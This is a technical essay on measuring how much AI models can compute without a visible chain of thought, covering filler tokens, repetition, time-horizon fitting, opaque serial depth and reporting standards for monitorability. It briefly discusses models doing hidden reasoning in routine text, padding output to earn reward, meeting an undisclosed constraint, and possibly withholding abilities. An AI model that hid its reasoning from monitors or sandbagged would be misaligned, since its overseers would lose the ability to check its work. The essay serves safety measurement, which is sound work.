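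### How a horizon test works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They timed skilled professionals on software tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours, and had AI agents attempt each task about eight times. They then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a slightly rearranged form, the curve is

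$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task and $t$ is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The left side is the *log-odds* of success, which is zero when the chance is 50%. The number $a$ is the log-odds on a one-minute task, and the slope $b$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon $h$ is the time at which the right side equals zero, so $h = 2^{a/b}$.

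If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the model completes 73% of one-minute tasks, 50% of four-minute tasks and 27% of sixteen-minute tasks, so its horizon is four minutes.

An answer-only horizon uses the same curve, but the model has to answer immediately. METR's longer tasks don't suit this test, because an agent has to write and run code to complete them. The test needs questions with short answers, such as maths problems, and human times for each one. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates such horizons for frontier models. Sheffield and colleagues, who cite it, think it is unclear how much the models underperformed because they put little effort into finding the answer when told to skip the reasoning.

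### From a gain in accuracy to a longer horizon

Suppose filler raises the log-odds of success by the same amount $D$ on every task. The curve moves up without changing its slope, and the new horizon is

$$h' = 2^{(a+D)/b} = h \cdot 2^{D/b}$$

The gain therefore multiplies the horizon by $2^{D/b}$, whatever the horizon was before. A steeper slope gives a smaller factor, because the model's chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer.

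Counting filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on nested arithmetic from 45.8% to 57.0%, or from −0.17 to 0.28 in log-odds, so $D$ is about 0.45. The horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.9 with an assumed slope of $b = 0.5$, or 1.4 with an assumed slope of $b = 1$. Baherwani and colleagues generated these problems by computer and have no human times for them, so a horizon can't be measured on them directly.

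Kwa and colleagues' results suggest a rough range for the slope. The models they tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. An 80% chance of success is a log-odds of 1.39, so their slopes were between about 0.54 and 0.69, which would put the factor for Opus 4.5 between 1.6 and 1.8. But those models could reason in writing and use tools. A model that has to answer in one forward pass might fail more abruptly as tasks get longer, which would make the slope steeper and the factor smaller.

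Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% range for $D$ is about 0.27 to 0.63, which gives a factor of 1.5 to 2.4 when $b = 0.5$. Both scores come from the same problems, so the true range is probably somewhat narrower.

A factor of 1.4 to 1.9 is large enough to affect comparisons between models. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' time horizons doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. At that rate, the factor equals three to six months of progress.

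The straight line in $\log_2 t$ is also an approximation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming it. They found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an answer-only test had a similar flat stretch, a small gain from filler could multiply the horizon several times for a model at the lower end of that stretch, but would raise it much less for a model beyond it. Their curve describes agents on software tasks, so an answer-only test would need its own curve.

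### Whether the gain is equal on every task

The formula assumes that $D$ is the same on every task, but the measured gains differ widely. The table converts scores from Brauer and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues into log-odds and shows the factor by which the horizon would grow if every task in a test gained as much as the one in that row.

| Model and task | $D$ | Factor if $b = 0.5$ | Factor if $b = 1$ |
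|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, system of equations | 1.24 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3, one-fact addition | 0.78 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3, letter position | 0.40 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3, two-fact addition | 0.17 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, multiplication | 0.57 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, nested arithmetic | 0.45 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, multiplication | 0.38 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
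| DeepSeek V3.2, nested arithmetic | −0.08 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For DeepSeek V3, the factor ranges from 1.3 to 5.6 depending on the task. A horizon measured with filler would therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks in the test. There would be a large benefit on a test with many equation problems and hardly any on one with many two-fact sums.

Filler also produces no measurable gain for models that can barely do a task, but this is weak evidence for or against an equal gain in log-odds, because such a gain is tiny in percentage points when accuracy is near zero. Adding 0.45 to the log-odds raises a score of 45.8% to 57.0% but a score of 1% only to 1.6%, a change too small to detect reliably with a test of 1,000 problems.

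Models that score between 10% and 20% give a better test. Filler raised Llama 4 Maverick's multiplication score from 77.0% to 82.7%, a $D$ of 0.36. The same $D$ would have raised its nested-arithmetic score from 13.6% to about 18%, but filler raised it only to 14.1%. The standard error is about one point, so the shortfall is too large to be chance, and for this model at least, the gain was smaller on the harder task.

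There is a structural reason to expect this in general. Filler gives a model more parallel computation but almost no extra depth. Tasks that take people longer probably tend to involve more steps that depend on each other, and once a chain of steps is too long for one forward pass, filler can't help. In that case $D$ shrinks as $t$ grows. If it falls by $c$ with each doubling of task length from a value of $D_0$ on one-minute tasks, the new horizon is

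$$h' = 2^{(a + D_0)/(b + c)}$$

For the model with a four-minute horizon, let $D_0 = 0.6$ and $c = 0.1$. The gain on four-minute tasks is then 0.4, and the simple formula predicts that the horizon grows by a factor of 1.7. The actual factor is 1.6, which raises the horizon to 6.4 minutes. The model's 80% horizon more than doubles, from 35 to 77 seconds, because filler helps most on short tasks. Reporting only one of these two horizons would overstate or understate how useful filler is.

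### Three ways to run the test

**No added tokens.** The simplest convention is to put nothing between the question and the answer. Researchers then have no filler to choose, and the results are easy to compare with older ones. The main objection is that the test may understate what a model can compute in a forward pass, which matters if the horizon is meant as an upper bound on hidden reasoning.

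Even without added filler or repetition, some tokens follow the question. Chat formats put a few marker tokens between the user's message and the reply, and many test prompts include a label such as "Answer:". A model can compute at these positions too, so two models with different chat formats start with slightly different numbers of them.

Researchers could instead give every model the same extra text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300 or a second copy of the problem. If they choose it in advance, nobody can adjust it to favour a particular model.

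The same filler doesn't suit every model equally well. Counting is the best filler for Claude Opus 4.5 and does nothing for Qwen3-235B on multiplication, although other fillers help it on other tasks. Tokenizers also split the same text differently, so 300 numbers may give one model twice as many tokens as another. Researchers can match the number of tokens, as Baherwani and colleagues did, but then each model sees a slightly different text. A time horizon measured with a fixed filler therefore partly reflects how well that filler suits each model.

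A third option is to try many kinds and amounts of extra text on each model and report the highest horizon. This comes closest to an upper bound on what the model can do in one pass, which is the useful number for a safety case. A test with the wrong filler could understate the model's ability, so it isn't reliable evidence against a dangerous amount of hidden reasoning.

Reporting the best of many settings also overstates accuracy, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose 17 types of filler have no effect on a model that solves half of 1,000 problems. If the 17 runs were independent, the highest score would be about 2.8 points above the model's true accuracy on average. With 170 problems, the number of tasks in Kwa's test, it would be about 7 points above, enough to lengthen the measured horizon by a factor of 1.5 if $b = 0.5$. Using the same problems in every run reduces this bias,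 and trying more filler lengths and more numbers of solved examples increases it.

Researchers can remove most of the bias by choosing the best setting on half of the tasks and measuring the horizon on the other half. Each half gives a noisier result than the full set would, so the test needs more tasks, each with a human completion time.

Sheffield and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to draw out a model's answer-only ability. Light prompting may miss some of the model's abilities, including any it deliberately withholds. Heavy finetuning on similar problems may teach it new ones, which would overstate what the original model could do. Trying different fillers is a mild form of prompting, so the score with the best filler setting is not an upper bound on the model's ability.

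### How the choice affects the trend

Kwa and colleagues trust the trend in their time horizons more than any single horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, so a set that happens to be easy for models raises all their horizons together and leaves the trend almost unchanged. But filler helps some models a lot and others not at all, so measuring with it can change the trend.

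Suppose three models came out a year apart, with horizons of 1, 2 and 4 minutes without added tokens. The horizon doubles every twelve months. If filler does nothing for the first two models and multiplies the third one's horizon by 1.9, the horizons become 1, 2 and 7.6 minutes. A line fitted to their logarithms gives a doubling time of about eight months. The doubling time is shorter only because the newest model can use filler.

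Whether the faster trend is misleading depends on what the horizon is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how much a model can compute before it answers, the newest model has improved faster, and a test without filler would hide this. But the acceleration may be temporary. If a fourth model also gains a factor of 1.9 from filler, its horizon will again be twice the third model's, and the trend with filler will run parallel to the trend without it. The trend with filler will stay steeper only if each new generation gains more from filler than the last.

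Using the same filler for every model could exaggerate the change, because filler sometimes slightly lowers an older model's accuracy, as it did on two of the eight tasks in Lanham's 2023 experiment. Choosing the best setting for each model avoids this if "no added tokens" is one of the settings, because an older model then never scores below its baseline. The best score may be partly due to luck, but luck would lengthen all the horizons by similar factors if the researchers tried the same number of settings on every model. If they tried more on the newest models, luck would steepen the trend too.

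The assumption that older models gain nothing is only roughly right. GPT-4 already gained about 10 points on grade-school maths problems in 2023. Researchers would need to retest the older models on horizon tasks, but companies have withdrawn some of those models. Kwa and colleagues could no longer run the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they used similar models instead.

### Repetition as a separate condition

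Repetition needs a separate test from filler because it can improve the model's reading of the problem as well as add token positions for computation. Only the extra computation is relevant to how much a model can work out from a problem it has already read, but a time horizon measured with repetition also includes any improvement in reading.

A reasonable argument for including that improvement is that the people who set the human times could reread a problem as often as they liked, so giving the model a second copy makes the comparison fairer. Repetition is also easy to use on models whose interfaces don't let researchers write the start of the reply, because the second copy can go in the user's message. It is still hard to ensure that these models answer immediately.

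One objection to measuring time horizons with repetition is that the benefit depends on how researchers wrote the problem. Repetition may help a lot if a long list comes before the question and very little if the question comes first, even though people take about as long to solve both versions. Researchers who want to remove the reading handicap could put the question first in every problem, without adding any text.

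Repetition also adds more tokens to longer problems, so a 500-token problem gets 500 more while a 50-token problem gets only 50. Problems that take people longer often have longer statements, so repetition could help more on long tasks, while filler probably helps less on them because of the depth limit. The two could therefore change the slope of the curve in opposite directions, and combining them as "extra tokens" would hide that difference.

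To separate the effect of repeating the problem from the effect of adding tokens, researchers could run each model with no added tokens, with a second copy of the problem, and with filler of the same token length as that copy. The difference between the results with repetition and with filler would show how much depends on the words in the added text, though not why those words help.

### What a deployed model has after the question

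Models usually write out their reasoning on hard problems, so an answer-only time horizon is useful mainly as an estimate of how much a model could work out without a reader seeing it. The relevant measurement therefore includes the text that a deployed model could use for hidden work.

Such a model rarely writes rows of dots, but it often restates the request before answering, and a coding agent writes status messages, file names and standard pieces of code. All of this text comes after the question, and each token gives the model another position at which to compute. Kimi K2.5 gained from filler that researchers asked it to write. Routine text might work as well, or it might work worse because choosing sensible words uses more of the model's capacity than counting does. Baherwani and colleagues did not test natural reasoning text as filler, but they suggest it as a next step.

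One of their other experiments comes close. They trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of grade-school maths questions. The model wrote reasoning for each question, and its reward went up when the second answer was right and when the second piece of reasoning made up a small share of the total. This gave the model an incentive to do some of the work on the second question while writing about the first, but it found it easier to make the first piece of reasoning longer. Deleting that text did not lower accuracy on the second question, so the model was not using it for hidden work. This is weak evidence that models can't do hidden work, because this model could earn its reward by padding and had no incentive to learn anything harder.

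None of the three conventions closely matches this situation. A test without added tokens leaves out the routine text. Repetition approximates a model restating the request fairly well, while fixed filler approximates other routine text less closely. A more realistic test would insert typical opening sentences from real replies after the question, then force the model to answer immediately. In a synthetic test, extra tokens have already helped a model meet a constraint that the model did not disclose.

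The time horizon without added tokens is the best main series for tracking progress, because researchers can measure it the same way for every model. For safety, they should also report the horizon with the best filler or repetition setting, chosen on separate tasks. Otherwise they risk underestimating the newest models, for which hidden reasoning matters most.

### Opaque serial depth

A horizon depends on prompts, tasks and human times. *Opaque serial depth* avoids all of these, because researchers can calculate it from a model's design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a neural network as

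$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $f$ is the function the network computes, $C$ is any circuit of simple operations that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through $C$ from input to output. Taking the minimum over circuits keeps inefficient ways of writing the calculation from counting as extra depth. The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of model parameters, because otherwise a lookup table of every possible input and its answer would make any function look shallow.

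For *opaque* serial depth, paths also stop at every interpretable point, such as a written token, so a chain of thought doesn't increase it.

The result depends on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, propose a stricter rule. A token counts if the model learned to produce it by imitating human-readable text, and if developers have neither added new kinds of output to the vocabulary nor changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Tokens still count after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the chain of thought hard to read, so developers can work out the depth before they train the model. However, the measure doesn't show whether anyone can follow the reasoning.

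They also give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the vectors, $S$ is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a standard transformer with DeepSeek V3's 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, a 100-token prompt gives 61 × (52 + 7 + 17) = 4,636. Adding 300 tokens of filler raises this by 2.6%, to 4,758. Filler affects the depth only through $\log_2 S$, because attention can add up the contributions from all positions in pairs, then pairs of pairs. Sheffield and colleagues quote a model's depth at its maximum context length, so filler that fits within this limit would not change the published figure.

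This doesn't depend on who writes the filler. A dot that the model writes is an ordinary token with a place in human text, so it ends the path just as a word would. Two kinds of model are different:

- **New tokens without human meaning.** The abstract tokens that Ramji and colleagues added to a model's vocabulary don't count as interpretable under Sheffield's rule. A sequence of 128 of them multiplies the depth by about 128.
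- **Recurrent layers.** These pass a state from each position to the next, so by Brown-Cohen's analysis the depth grows with the number of tokens instead of its logarithm. Filler could then add real serial computation. Some recurrent layers, such as those in Mamba models, can do the same calculation in parallel, and Sheffield and colleagues find that these increase depth only moderately.

Filler can lengthen a standard transformer's answer-only horizon while leaving its depth almost unchanged. Depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row, while the horizon reflects how well it uses those steps and how much it computes in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of frontier models of the current type would double only every three to four years if present trends continued. If answer-only horizons grow faster than that, most of the growth must come from something other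 than depth.

### What a horizon report has to state

Developers publish little of the information needed to judge how well their models can be monitored. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to share evidence on how architecture and training affect others' ability to monitor their models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers disclose four indicators, two on the quality of the chain of thought and two on the effectiveness of monitoring. An audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covers all four. Answer-only time horizons would complement these indicators by estimating how much a model can do without a chain of thought.

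For readers to compare two answer-only horizons, each report would have to state:

1. The exact text between the question and the answer, its length in that model's tokens, and whether the researchers or the model wrote it.
2. The number of solved examples in the prompt, and whether they contained the same extra text.
3. How the researchers made the model answer at once, and how many answers they discarded because the model reasoned in words, since the selection effect can inflate the horizon.
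4. The horizon without added tokens on the same tasks, with separate results for filler and repetition.
5. The slope of each curve, or both the 50% and 80% horizons, so that readers can see whether the gain shrinks on longer tasks.
6. The number of settings tried, and whether the researchers chose the best one on separate tasks.
7. The source of the human times. In one of Kwa's comparisons, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. That difference cancels out when two models face the same tasks, but not when the reports used different people.
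8. The model's opaque serial depth. A company that keeps its architecture secret can give this as a multiple of the depth of a public model, as Sheffield and colleagues suggest.
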